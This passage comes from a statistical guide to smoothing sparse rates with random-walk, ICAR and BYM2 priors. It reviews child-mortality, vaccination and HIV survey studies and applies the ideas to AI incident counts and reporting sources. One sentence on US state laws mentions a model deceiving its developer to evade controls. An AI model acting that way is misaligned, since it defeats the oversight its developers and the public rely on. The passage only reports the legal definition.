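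RW2 gives smoother curves. *Gaussian process priors with Markov properties for effective reproduction number inference* (2025) favours a smooth prior for disease transmission because immunity, control measures and new variants take time to have an effect. It also warns that RW2 is not suitable for irregularly spaced data. This would be a problem for incident counts by model release, since releases come at uneven intervals, but not for monthly counts.

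The same step variance, s, has different effects under RW1 and RW2. *Spatio-temporal modelling of electric vehicle charging demand* (2026) points out that RW2 links each period to its four nearest neighbours. The variance of a middle period given those four is s/6. If the companion app's four neighbouring years were all at 6, a step variance of 0.1 would give an estimate of 6.3 under RW2 and 6.8 under RW1.

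The third common choice is the *first-order autoregressive prior*, or AR(1), in which each period keeps only a fraction ρ of the previous departure from a long-run level:

α_t = ρα_(t−1) + step

Departures from the long-run level therefore fade over time. Li and colleagues' default prior gives a 90% probability that the correlation between consecutive periods is above 0.7, and their software adds a straight-line trend so the long-run level can rise or fall.

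The choice among these priors matters most for forecasts. Suppose a rate is known to be exactly 4 in one period and exactly 6 in the next. The table gives the central forecasts for the following three periods.

| Prior | Next period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| RW1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| RW2 | 9 | 13.5 | 20.3 |
| AR(1) with ρ = 0.7 and a long-run level of 4 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

Knorr-Held (1999), in *Bayesian Modelling of Inseparable Space-Time Variation in Disease Risk*, recommends the second-order random walk (RW2) for predicting future rates. RW2 can project a steady rise forward, whereas RW1 forecasts stay flat after the last observation. However, RW2 also extends a rise that was about to end, and its forecasts soon become very uncertain. Three periods ahead, the forecast variance is 14 times the step variance under RW2, compared with three times under RW1.

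### Borrowing from neighbours on a map

A random walk treats periods as places along a line, each one next to the period before and the period after. The Handbook of Spatial Statistics describes autoregressive time series as a special case of *conditional autoregressions*, in which the units can have any pattern of neighbours. The version most common in disease mapping is the *intrinsic conditional autoregressive* (ICAR) prior. For a region with n_i neighbours it is

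S_i given all other regions ~ Normal(average of the neighbours' values, σ²/n_i)

As in a random walk, the model assumes that linked regions have similar values, with variance σ² for the difference across each link. More links make a region's value more predictable, so its variance given its neighbours is inversely proportional to its number of links.

Suppose a county has three cases and a raw rate of 15, its neighbours all have a rate of 6, and σ² = 1. The county's estimate is 11.9 with one neighbour, 10.4 with two (as in the random walk), and 8.5 with five. Averaging the neighbours' rates on the log scale gives their geometric mean, so two neighbours at 3 and 12 have the same effect as two at 6. Each neighbour's estimate also depends on its own neighbours, so information can spread across the map, weakening with distance.

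The analyst must supply the list of neighbours. Most studies count two regions as neighbours if they share a border. Riebler, Sørbye and colleagues consider this reasonable when regions are similar in size and form a regular pattern (*An intuitive Bayesian spatial model for disease mapping that accounts for scaling*, 2016). The prior can also give some pairs of neighbours more weight than others, for example according to the length of their shared border.

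Besag, York and Mollié introduced the approach to disease mapping in 1991, in *Bayesian image restoration, with two applications in spatial statistics*. One of their examples was thyroid cancer among women in the 94 départements of mainland France, with 2,588 deaths in eight years. They tested the method by treating their smoothed map as the truth, generating new random counts from it, and estimating the risks from those counts. Smoothing reduced the mean squared error of the log risks by almost three quarters compared with the raw rates, and the 80% intervals contained the true value in 81 of the 94 départements. This test was easier than recovering an arbitrary pattern, because the same model had already smoothed the map used as the truth.

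Cancers among people under 25 in Greater Manchester were a harder example, with 1,904 cases spread over 216 wards. The raw map had no obvious pattern. After smoothing, the north-west of the county stood out, and Besag and colleagues noted that this part was mainly residential and free of major industrial pollution. Yet every ward's 90% interval included the average risk, so the model showed a pattern across many wards but could not establish that any single ward was unusual. Besag and colleagues warned that almost any analysis at this scale is likely to be precarious.

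The ICAR prior can also blur a real boundary, such as a sudden change in risk at the edge of a city. Besag and colleagues proposed a variant that penalises the absolute difference between neighbours instead of the squared difference. A region's most probable value is then the median of its neighbours' values, and large jumps are penalised less. The two versions gave almost identical estimates in Greater Manchester.

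The ICAR prior describes only the differences between regions, not their overall level, so its joint distribution is *improper*, meaning that its total probability is not finite. Datta, Hodges and colleagues (2019), in *Spatial disease mapping using directed acyclic graph auto-regressive (DAGAR) models*, explain that the prior therefore cannot generate data but usually still gives a valid posterior. Multiplying the neighbours' average by a number ρ below 1 can make the distribution proper, but ρ is then hard to interpret. Even a very high ρ produces only modest correlation between regions, and a negative ρ can make neighbours positively correlated. Datta and colleagues proposed an alternative in which ρ does measure correlation. In simulations, it recovered the true pattern much better when spatial correlation was modest and about equally well when it was strong.

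### Smooth and independent differences between regions

A region may also differ from its neighbours for reasons they don't share. A model with only the ICAR term has to treat such differences as part of a smooth pattern, and Riebler and colleagues warn that this gives misleading estimates. The 1991 model avoids the problem by giving each region both a smooth effect S_i and an independent effect e_i. Statisticians call it the *BYM model*, after Besag, York and Mollié.

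If independent differences dominate, a region's estimate moves toward the overall average, much as the estimates for the six deployments did in the gamma-Poisson model. If smooth differences dominate, it moves toward the region's neighbours. For the county with three cases, suppose the overall average is 4, the neighbours are at 6, and the prior variance is 0.5 in either case. The estimate is 8.8 when it moves toward the overall average and 10.4 when it moves toward the neighbours. Besag and colleagues expected one kind of difference to dominate in most applications, but thought an analyst would not usually know in advance which one.

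In the original BYM model, the variances of the independent and spatial effects are hard to compare. The first describes how much the independent effects differ across the whole map, while the σ² of the ICAR prior describes how far a region is likely to be from its neighbours' average. Setting both to 0.5 therefore does not give the two effects equal importance.

The *BYM2* form, which Simpson and colleagues proposed and Riebler and colleagues examined in detail, replaces the two variances with a total variance σ² and a mixing share φ:

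S_i + e_i = σ × (√φ × u_i + √(1 − φ) × v_i)

Here u_i is an ICAR effect rescaled to have a typical variance of 1, and v_i is an independent normal effect with variance 1. If σ² = 0.25 and φ = 0.8, smooth differences contribute a variance of 0.20 and independent differences contribute 0.05. At φ = 0 the map provides no information, and at φ = 1 all differences are smooth. The default prior in the SUMMER software slightly favours independent differences, with a two-thirds probability that φ is below 0.5.

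Riebler and colleagues tested whether φ can be estimated from data, using simulated counts on a map of 366 districts in Sardinia. The average estimate was about 0.05 when the true differences between districts were independent, and between 0.90 and 0.93 when they were entirely smooth. When all districts had the same risk, there was no variation to divide, so the prior determined the estimate, which averaged 0.26 under the default prior and close to 0.5 under a uniform one.

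These simulations had at least 15 expected cases in every district. Real data on childhood and youth diabetes in Sardinia had only 619 cases, fewer than two per district on average. The posterior distribution for φ covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1, so the data could not show whether neighbouring districts were alike. This hardly affected the estimated risks, because the data were also consistent with one constant risk for the whole island. The choice of φ would matter more with sparse counts and large true differences, as the estimates of 8.8 and 10.4 illustrate.

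### Scaling and sum-to-zero constraints

The ICAR effect in BYM2 needs rescaling because its overall variance depends on the shape of the map. Riebler and colleagues set the ICAR parameter to 1 for several maps and calculated each map's typical variance, which is the geometric mean of the variances across its regions.

| Map | Number of regions | Typical variance |
|---|---|---|
| Mittelfranken, Germany | 12 | 0.29 |
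| Arnsberg, Germany | 12 | 0.40 |
| All of Germany | 544 | 0.56 |
| Continental United States | 3,111 | 4.78 |

On the log scale, a one-standard-deviation difference multiplies or divides the rate by 1.7 when the typical variance is 0.29, and by 8.9 when it is 4.78. A prior that implies modest differences between districts in Mittelfranken would therefore imply very large ones between American counties. Typical variances differ by more than a third even between the two German areas with 12 districts each. Dividing the ICAR effect by the square root of the typical variance removes this dependence on the map, so σ has about the same meaning everywhere. Li and colleagues rescale random walks in the same way, which also deals with the difference between RW1 and RW2 step variances.

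The other technical requirement is that the effects sum to zero, because ICAR and random-walk priors describe only differences between effects. Suppose the overall level μ is 1.39, the log of 4. Subtracting 1 from μ and adding 1 to every region's effect would leave all the rates and all the differences between regions unchanged, so neither the data nor the ICAR prior would favour one version over the other. The constraint removes this ambiguity by making μ the average level and the effects departures from it. *Adaptive Gaussian Markov Random Fields for Child Mortality Estimation* (2023) gives the same reason for constraining an RW1 trend in a model that has an overall level.

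The RW2 prior also does not penalise straight lines, so in a model with both an RW2 trend and a separate linear trend, the slope could be assigned to either one.

Maps with islands need a separate constraint for each connected group of regions, making the smooth effects sum to zero within that group. If a country consists of a mainland and an archipelago with no links between them, the smooth effects cannot represent a difference in average risk between the two, so the independent effects or a covariate must do so. The same would happen with AI products if an analyst sorted them into unlinked groups.

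### When a region departs from the shared trend

Without the interaction δ_it, every region's rate would rise and fall by the same percentage. Knorr-Held (2000) described four priors for the interaction, each combining one of the time terms with one of the regional terms. The last column of the table shows how far a county would be expected to depart this year from the level predicted by the other terms, under each prior and before seeing the county's new data. In this example, the county was 20% above its predicted level last year. Its neighbours matched their predicted levels last year but are 10% above them this year.

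| Type | What it assumes about departures | When it suits | Expected departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Independent in every region and period | One-off local events | 0% |
| II | Each region follows its own random walk | Lasting regional trends with no geographic pattern | 20% |
| III | Neighbouring regions have similar departures, unrelated from one period to the next | Brief events that affect several adjacent regions | 10% |
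| IV | Neighbouring regions change in similar ways between periods | Causes that persist and extend over an area, such as pollution or infection | 32% |

Under Type IV, the expected departure is the county's own value last year plus the neighbours' average change. On the rate scale, these multiply to give 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32. If the county had no data this year, the interaction could contribute only this expected departure to its estimate. Types I and II do not need a list of neighbours, so an analyst without a map can use them.

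Knorr-Held compared the four types of interaction on lung cancer deaths among white men aged 55 to 64 in the 88 counties of Ohio from 1968 to 1988. He measured fit by the deviance, which is lower when a model fits the observed counts more closely. The median deviance was 2,187 with no interaction, 2,142 with Type III, 2,106 with Type IV, 2,083 with Type I and 2,071 with Type II. These figures measure fit to the data used to fit the models, so they do not show which model would best predict new deaths.

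Two adjacent counties show how the priors differ. Relative to the state's trend, deaths were falling in highly urban Hamilton County and rising in rural Clermont County. Type II estimated each county's trend independently and captured both. Type IV also captured the fall in Hamilton but estimated a weaker rise in Clermont, because it assumed that neighbours would change together. For Clermont, the estimates from Types I and III were hard to distinguish from those of the model with no interaction. Type I estimates each cell's departure using only that cell's data, and a county with few deaths has too little.

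An interaction adds one unknown per cell, or 1,848 for Ohio. It also needs extra constraints to keep it from absorbing the shared trend or the lasting regional differences. A Type IV prior for Ohio describes only 1,740 independent contrasts, so constraints must determine the other 108. Knorr-Held advised dropping only main terms that are not part of the chosen interaction. Without a shared trend, for example, a Type II model would estimate each county's trend separately, and one county's data would no longer help estimate another's trend.

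A complex space-time interaction may not change the estimates much. Mercer, Wakefield and colleagues (2015), in *Space-Time Smoothing of Complex Survey Data*, tried all four interaction types on child mortality in 21 regions of Tanzania over six five-year periods. Types II to IV did not substantially alter the estimates, so the researchers chose Type I, the simplest.

### Fitting the models

Unlike the gamma-Poisson model, these models have no simple formula for the posterior distribution. One way to compute it is *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC), which draws a long series of random values. Each draw changes one or more unknowns, and the rules for accepting changes make values eventually occur in proportion to their posterior probability. The average of a region's draws estimates its rate, and the middle 95% of them give an interval.

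MCMC can approximate the posterior as closely as time allows, but successive draws resemble each other, so it may need many of them. Besag and colleagues discarded the first 1,000 cycles and then used 10,000 more, storing every tenth or twentieth. Knorr-Held ran 2.5 million iterations for each Ohio model to obtain 2,500 almost independent samples.

Most recent work on health surveys uses *integrated nested Laplace approximation* (INLA) instead. For one set of variances and mixing shares, the method finds the most probable values of all the regional and time effects, then approximates the posterior around them with a normal distribution. It repeats this for other plausible variances and shares, then averages the results, giving more weight to sets that agree better with the data and the priors.

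INLA is fast for these models for two reasons. First, the models have thousands of effects but only a few variances and shares, so there are few combinations of these to try. Second, each effect is directly linked to only a few others. In an RW1 trend, for example, each period has at most two direct neighbours, so the matrix that describes the links is almost all zeros, which a computer can skip. *Approximate Bayesian Inference for the Interaction Types 1, 2, 3 and 4* (2022) uses INLA to fit all four of Knorr-Held's interactions.

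Speed matters less for a developer with few products. Six deployments over 12 months make only 72 cells, and MCMC could fit a model of that size on an ordinary computer. Running MCMC would also check INLA's approximation, which is worth doing when many cells have no incidents.

### The SUMMER package

Li and colleagues' SUMMER is a free package for the statistical language R that fits these models with INLA. Researchers first built it to estimate child mortality, and the UN's child mortality group has used it for official yearly estimates in regions of 22 countries in Africa and Asia. It has three main functions for data over space and time. The function smoothSurvey calculates weighted direct estimates from individual survey records and smooths them, while smoothDirect smooths direct estimates the analyst has already calculated. The function smoothCluster models counts from each sampled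 cluster of households with the beta-binomial distribution. The package's documentation page, *SUMMER* by Li, Martin and colleagues, also lists smoothArea and smoothUnit for basic area-level and unit-level models.

The user chooses RW1, RW2 or AR(1) as the time model and one of the four interaction types, and supplies a table of ones and zeros showing which regions are neighbours. A trend can have yearly steps even when the data come in five-year blocks, but all blocks must be the same length.

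In an example with simulated data on deaths in the first month of life, the direct estimates for four regions ranged from 31 to 67 deaths per 1,000 births. Spatial smoothing narrowed the range to 50 to 60 without changing the order of the regions. The central region's estimate moved furthest, from 31 to 50, because it was both the lowest and, on the logit scale, the least precise.

When the same example added time, the function that calculates direct estimates returned no estimate for three of the central region's first four periods, because the survey had recorded no deaths in them. If the smoothing step treats such cells as missing, it discards evidence that rates were low and biases the results upward. In the medical pilot, with a true rate of 4 per 100,000 and 20,000 conversations a period, 45% of periods would have no incidents, and the average raw rate in the remaining periods would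 be 7.3 per 100,000. Using smoothCluster avoids this bias.

Users also need to know which build of the package they have. According to R-universe's *NEWS* (2025), the change log on one of the sites that distribute it, version 2.0.0 corrects the Type II and Type IV interaction formulas in smoothSurvey and makes the function's labels for Types II and III match those in smoothDirect. The shorter change list for *SUMMER* on CRAN, the main archive of R packages, has an entry for the same version number but includes neither change. An analyst who publishes results from a "Type II model" should therefore also name the function and the build, and describe in words what the interaction assumes.

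## How well the method has worked on health surveys

Researchers have used these models on surveys of child deaths, vaccination and HIV, mostly in countries that do not register every birth and death. The studies below differ in how much their estimates relied on data from other years, data from other regions, and information about which regions border each other. This difference matters to an AI developer because its products have no map to show which ones are neighbors.

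### Child mortality in Tanzania

Mercer and colleagues estimated the proportion of children who died before age five in 21 regions of mainland Tanzania. They divided 1980 to 2009 into six five-year periods because regional samples were too small for yearly estimates. Their data came from six national household surveys and two surveillance sites, where staff visited every household three times a year. Survey interviewers recorded the births and deaths of each woman's children, so a survey from 2010 also covers earlier decades. Because the sources overlap, they supplied 573 direct estimates for the 126 combinations of region and period, an average of between four and five each.

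To calculate a direct estimate, the researchers divided the first five years of life into six age bands and estimated the monthly risk of death in each, using survey weights where the data came from a household survey. They multiplied the monthly chances of survival to get the chance of reaching age five, then subtracted this from 1 to get the mortality rate. Finally, they smoothed all the direct estimates on the logit scale with a space-time version of the Fay-Herriot model.

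Each of the 12 candidate models combined either RW1 or RW2 with one of six descriptions of how the data sources differ. The table shows the scores with RW2. Each score is the sum of the log probability densities that a model gives to each direct estimate when fitted to the others, so a score closer to zero means better prediction.

| Differences between sources that the model allows | Score |
|---|---|
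| None | −293.7 |
| A constant difference for each source | −286.4 |
| Constant differences that also vary by period | −282.5 |
| Constant differences that also vary by region | −192.9 |
| Constant differences that also vary by period and by region | −183.1 |
| All of these, plus a separate difference for every direct estimate | −183.4 |

Letting a source's error vary by region improved the score by more than 90 points. Using RW1 or RW2 made no difference to the best score. Mercer and colleagues suggest that the regional errors arose partly because surveys sent different field teams to different regions. A developer that relies on several review teams could have the same problem.

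In the chosen model, which scored −183.1, the smooth time trend accounted for 46% of the variation and independent differences between regions for 31%. Source differences that varied by region accounted for 11%, and smoothing between neighbours for 5%. The interaction between region and time accounted for 2%, so mortality changed almost in parallel across the country. The model could therefore estimate a cell with little data from the same region's record in other periods and from the trend shared by all 21 regions. Neither requires a list of neighbours, because the independent effects treat regions as exchangeable.

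The estimated variances also give the typical size of each effect. A region's odds of child death typically differed from the average by about 30%, one source's figure for a region was off by about 17%, and a region departed from the shared trend in a single period by only 7%. A jump in one survey's figure for one region was therefore more likely to be an error in that survey than a real change in mortality.

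The map's 5% share is uncertain because the 95% interval for the map term's variance parameter ran from 0.002 to 0.378. All 12 models included a map term, so comparing them does not show how well a model without one would have predicted.

To test the chosen model, Mercer and colleagues removed all the data for one region in one period, predicted the missing rate from the rest, and repeated this for every combination of region and period. The 95% intervals contained 92.5% of the 573 removed direct estimates, so about 43 fell outside, compared with the 29 that 95% coverage implies. Coverage for particular periods and regions ranged from 89.9% to 96.9%, and was 93.2% in the latest period. One possible reason for the shortfall is that the intervals allowed for uncertainty about the region's rate and for sampling error, but not for differences between sources.

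The test is good evidence that the model can fill a gap in a region's record, but weaker evidence that it can make estimates for a region with no record, because the region's other five periods stayed in the data each time. For a developer, this is most like estimating a missing month for an established product, which is easier than making estimates for a new launch.

Removing data also cannot reveal an error that all the sources share. The surveillance sites provided a partial check because their staff recorded deaths through regular visits, while the surveys relied on mothers' recollections. In the two regions with a site, the central estimates from both methods were very similar.

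### Measles vaccination in Nigeria

Dong and Wakefield found almost the opposite pattern in routine measles vaccination. They combined nine surveys from 2003 to 2018 for Nigeria's 37 states (counting the capital territory as one) and grouped children by six-month period of birth. Across six models with different interactions, the time terms explained an average of about 4% of the variation, while the map term and the interaction together explained about 88%. Overall coverage had been fairly stable, but it was generally lower in northern states than in southern ones.

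The split between the map and the interaction depended on the model. The table groups the six models by how a state's departure from the shared trend can develop over time. Each row covers two models, one with and one without similarity between neighbouring states' departures.

| Departures over time | Share explained by the map term | Share explained by the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Independent in each period | 79% to 81% | 9% |
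| AR(1) | 53% to 73% | 15% to 33% |
| RW2 | 13% to 18% | 72% to 76% |

The variance shares depend partly on the analyst's choice of model. When the model treated departures as independent in each period, the map term had to account for states that stayed low for years. When departures could persist, the interaction could account for much of the same pattern. The best-scoring model, which combined AR(1) with similarity between neighbours, attributed 53% of the variance to the map term and 33% to the interaction. The shares reported for Tanzania also depend partly on this choice, because they come from a model with independent departures.

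A model that ignored which states were neighbours could still have represented the difference between north and south, because it would have estimated a separate level for each state. But it would have pulled a northern state with few sampled children toward the national average, even though data from neighbouring states pointed to a lower figure. The Tanzanian result therefore doesn't guarantee that treating groups as exchangeable will be enough elsewhere.

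The length of the periods also affected the results. Dong and Wakefield could use a birth group only if all its children had the same opportunities for vaccination, and longer periods mixed children whose opportunities differed. Switching from six-month to 12-month groups cut the usable sample from 86,033 children to 61,900. It also cut the number of direct estimates for children who had not been through a mass campaign from 608 to 133, and left 35 of the 37 states with no such estimate for anyone born after 2012. Estimated coverage was generally higher with the longer periods, and the shared trend after 2012 changed from a slight fall to a slight rise. A developer could face a similar choice between months that contain few incidents and quarters that mix two model versions.

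### HIV in Kenya, Tanzania and Mozambique

A third study had data from only one period, so it could not borrow information from other periods. *HIV-prevalence mapping using Small Area Estimation in Kenya, Tanzania, and Mozambique* (Saldarriaga, 2020) applied the BYM model to surveys from 2007 to 2009. The surveys covered 39,258 people in 45 regions, with 308 to 1,942 people in each. Adjacent regions counted as neighbours even across national borders, so the estimates could borrow information across countries.

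Smoothing raised the low estimates, lowered the high ones and tended to reduce the standard errors, but large differences remained. In Tanzania, the estimated prevalence after smoothing was 16.2% in Iringa and 10.1% in the next highest region.

A model that borrows information will usually produce smaller standard errors even when it borrows from the wrong places, so smaller errors do not show that the estimates became more accurate. Smoothing also removed zero from the intervals of about four regions, which Saldarriaga counts as a benefit. However, intervals from a model on the logit scale always exclude zero, whether or not the model borrows from neighbouring regions. An earlier HIV map that drew on more data provides better support. Its estimates were systematically higher, but the intervals overlapped wherever Saldarriaga could compare them, and both analyses found the highest prevalence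 in the same regions.

### How the United Nations uses the models

The United Nations Inter-agency Group for Child Mortality Estimation (UN IGME), led by UNICEF, produces the UN's official child mortality figures. UN IGME's *Explanatory Notes* (2021) describes its model for regions within countries. The model treats deaths in each sampled cluster of households as beta-binomial counts and combines an RW2 trend, smooth and independent regional effects, and an interaction in which neighbouring regions change in similar ways. UN IGME fits the model separately for each country, using the SUMMER package.

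The group also makes two corrections that smoothing cannot provide. The first adjusts the survey data for deaths among children whose mothers have died of AIDS. Interviewers cannot reach these mothers, and their children are more likely to have died, so surveys underestimate child mortality. Pooling surveys that all miss the same families would only make the wrong estimate look more precise.

The second correction, called *benchmarking*, makes the regional estimates agree with the national estimate, which often draws on additional sources such as censuses. In its simplest form, benchmarking multiplies every regional rate by the same number. If two regions with equal numbers of births have estimates of 60 and 100 deaths per 1,000, but the national estimate is 88, both regional estimates rise by 10%, to 66 and 110. For the six AI deployments, the pooled rates from the gamma-Poisson model imply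 a total of 236 incidents, and the logs contain 238, so benchmarking would raise each rate by less than 1%.

UN IGME's *Subnational Under-five and Neonatal Mortality Estimates, 2000–2021* (2023) covers 422 large regions in 31 countries and 1,751 smaller areas in 24 countries. The estimates differ widely within countries. Nigeria's under-five mortality rate in 2021 was 111 deaths per 1,000 births, but the estimates for its states ranged from 52 to 253. In Chad, under-five mortality had fallen by 42% nationally since 2000, while regional changes ranged from a 75% fall to a 34% rise.

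Some of these estimates rest on little recent data. Those for Angola's 163 communes in 2021 come from a single 2015–2016 survey, so the model had to extend the trend about five years. The variance of an RW2 forecast five steps ahead is 55 times the step variance, even if all earlier values are known exactly. According to UN IGME's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026), the newest reliable national data point is on average 4.5 years old worldwide and 8 years old in low-income countries.

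UN IGME also uses a much simpler kind of pooling. When a country registers its deaths but has too few for a stable yearly rate, the group combines adjacent years, starting from the most recent. For children under five, it does this when the relative error exceeds 10%, which corresponds to fewer than about 100 deaths. With this method, a deployment as small as the medical pilot would go years without a usable rate.

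### When to model and how to check the results

In their 2025 guide to mapping health indicators, Dong and colleagues recommend fitting several models but preferring simple ones when they are precise enough. Their example is the proportion of pregnant women in Kenya who had at least four antenatal visits. The 47 counties had a median of 218 women and 35 sampled clusters. Direct estimates were probably good enough for the counties, where the widest 95% interval spanned 24 percentage points. The 300 smaller areas had medians of only 29 women and five clusters, and most of them needed smoothing because more than 60% had intervals wider than 24 points.

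The guide cites a Statistics Canada rule that allows unrestricted use of an estimate when its relative error is below 16.7%. A Poisson count needs at least 36 incidents to meet this threshold. Only consumer chat, with 200 incidents, would meet it without pooling.

A model can fill in areas with few or no observations, but those estimates then depend heavily on its assumptions. Dong and colleagues warn that below a certain amount of data, "no model can resuscitate the analysis", and suggest reporting larger areas instead. They also gave each county its own average in the model, so that estimates for small areas moved toward the county average instead of the national one. Without this, estimates tended to be too similar across the map. Even with it, similar estimates within a county may only mean that the survey had too little information to reveal differences.

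Comparing a detailed model with a coarser, more reliable one can reveal excessive smoothing. If the detailed model's estimates vary much less, it may have smoothed away real differences. In Kenya, the estimates for the 300 areas had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, compared with about 11 when every area was given its county's estimate. The detailed model had therefore not smoothed away the differences between counties.

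Smoothing can also hide a real shock by spreading it over the surrounding years. *Adaptive Gaussian Markov Random Fields for Child Mortality Estimation* examines this problem in Rwanda between 1985 and 2019, a period that includes the civil war and genocide. The paper's solution is to specify the timing of the shock in the model. This works for a known war, but it would not help a developer find an unexpected failure.

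Dong and colleagues also recommend adding up the local estimates and comparing the total with a reliable national figure. A large discrepancy suggests a mistake, but agreement proves little because local errors can cancel out. The totals can also agree because one deployment dominates them. The pooled rates for the six deployments reproduce the total number of incidents to within 1% mainly because consumer chat supplies most of them, so the match is almost no evidence that the rates for the companion app or the medical pilot are accurate.

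The best way to test a model is to compare its estimates with the true values, usually from a census, but for many health indicators no true values are available. Researchers then use simulations or test how well the model predicts areas left out of the fit. According to the guide, statisticians have not agreed on the best way to run the second kind of test.

Even a good model's estimates may be too uncertain to rank. Many Kenyan counties had estimates between 50% and 70% with heavily overlapping uncertainty ranges, so ordering them by their central estimates could mislead. An alternative is to report the *exceedance probability*, the posterior probability that a rate is above a chosen threshold. With the example's prior of two incidents in 50,000 conversations, the probability that the true rate exceeds 4 per 100,000 is 95% for tutoring, 85% for the companion app and 62% for the new agent.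 The companion app has the highest pooled rate, but there is stronger evidence that tutoring's rate exceeds 4 per 100,000.

### What made these results possible

All these studies started from surveys with a known sampling design, which the researchers needed to calculate survey weights. Wakefield and colleagues count more than 400 Demographic and Health Surveys in over 90 countries since 1984, and the other main survey programme, UNICEF's Multiple Indicator Cluster Surveys, uses the same basic design. This consistency has allowed very large analyses. For example, *Changes in the spatial distribution of the under-five mortality rate* (Li, Hsiao and colleagues, 2019) used 122 surveys from 35 African countries. Even when the design is known, weights cannot correct for selection that depends on the outcome itself, as with the mothers who died of AIDS.

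The regions also stayed the same over time. The model gave each Tanzanian region its own lasting level of mortality across all periods, so a region's record from the 1980s could help estimate its mortality in the 2000s. If the regions had changed between periods, the model could not have separated these lasting levels from short-term changes.

The sources also shared a case definition, since a death before the fifth birthday means the same thing in every survey, even if some interviewers miss more deaths than others. Vaccination was harder, and Dong and Wakefield could separate routine doses from campaign doses only because the World Health Organization had published the dates, places and target ages of the campaigns.

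Mercer and colleagues also had between four and five direct estimates per cell, so they could tell when one survey disagreed with the others about a region. With only one estimate per cell, as in a developer's single incident log, the model could not have reliably distinguished an error in the source from a real change in the rate.

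## What AI incident counts measure and miss

AI incident records rarely have the advantages of the health surveys, such as a known sampling design and a fixed case definition. An incident enters a record only if a person or an automatic filter detects it and someone then reports it, so the expected number of recorded incidents in a cell is

expected count = exposure × true rate × chance of detection × chance of reporting

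Suppose a product has one million conversations in a quarter, or 10 units of exposure, and a true rate of 4 incidents per 100,000 conversations. About 40 incidents occur. If the safety staff detect half of them and report half of those they detect, the record contains about 10. The table shows four changes that would each double the expected count in the next quarter.

| Change | Exposure | True rate | Detection | Reporting | Expected count |
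|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first quarter) | 10 | 4 | 50% | 50% | 10 |
| Twice as much use | 20 | 4 | 50% | 50% | 20 |
| A more dangerous product | 10 | 8 | 50% | 50% | 20 |
| A better detector | 10 | 4 | 100% | 50% | 20 |
| Fuller reporting | 10 | 4 | 50% | 100% | 20 |

An analyst who has only the counts cannot tell these explanations apart, and more data of the same kind would not help, because all four predict the same counts. The spatial models had a similar ambiguity between the overall level and the regional effects, but a sum-to-zero constraint removed it without changing any estimated rate. Here, the estimated true rate depends on which assumption the analyst uses to remove the ambiguity. An analyst who assumes that detection stayed constant would conclude that the true rate doubled, while one who assumes that detection doubled would conclude that the true rate did not change.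 Estimating the true rate therefore requires outside information about exposure, detection and reporting.

### Three sources of counts

A developer can grade a sample of its own traffic. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system of this kind at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. It estimates prevalence, the share of views that went to content that breaks a given policy. A uniform random sample would contain few violations, so the system gives each item a sampling weight:

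weight = views^ν × (risk score^γ + ε)

The risk score comes from an existing safety model. When γ is zero, the score has no effect on sampling, and a higher γ concentrates the sample on items that look risky. The small constant ε gives every viewed item some chance of selection. A language model then labels the sampled items, and the estimate divides each item's contribution by its probability of selection, as survey weights do. A poor risk score therefore widens the interval but does not bias the estimate. One daily sample provides estimates for many countries and parts of the site, and the smaller segments are well suited to partial pooling.

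Graded samples have known exposure and do not depend on user complaints. At Pinterest, prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, partly because some users do not report harmful content they sought out. But outsiders seldom see the results, and Pinterest keeps its absolute figures for sensitive policies confidential.

Governments can also require reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report to the EU AI Office. No one is required to combine or publish these reports. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, July 2026) described enforcement of the Act as still to come.

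California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws requiring developers of the most advanced models to report incidents, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act applies from 2027. All three states use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", and Arnold and Llerena point out that three of its four categories require actual harm. The other category covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and only if the incident shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

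California's law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, a report must contain the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the office does not have to produce its first anonymised annual summary until 2027, so the law has not yet required any public count. Future summaries may contain counts without denominators, because developers do not have to report any measure of exposure.

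Low numbers in those summaries would be hard to interpret. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) list fuller reporting of serious incidents among California's remaining tasks. But Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that vague or very broad requirements can discourage reporting or flood a regulator with poor data. They recommend mandatory reports for narrowly defined severe events and voluntary reports for the rest. Counts of less severe events would then depend on people's willingness to report them.

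The third source is the news. The AI Incident Database (AIID) accepts public submissions, most of them news articles, and its editors group articles about the same event into one record. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. When editors cannot establish an event's date, they may use the date of a lawsuit or the first public report, which can put the incident in the wrong period. A similar database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, contains many more duplicates. Mengesha and colleagues note that both tend to over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English.

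| | Graded samples | Mandatory reports | News databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Known to the developer | Usually missing | Missing |
| Main detection problem | Grader errors | Harm outside the developer's view | Events that journalists never hear about |
| Main reporting problem | Results stay private | Narrow definitions and doubtful compliance | Preference for dramatic stories |
| Typical delay | About a day at Pinterest | Up to 15 days under SB 53 | Often months |

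### News records compared with official reports

Self-driving cars provide a rare chance to compare news records with a better source. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AIID, which had 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents for the 128 months from July 2014 to February 2025. The AIID recorded none in 57% of those months, and the mean reporting delay was 170 days.

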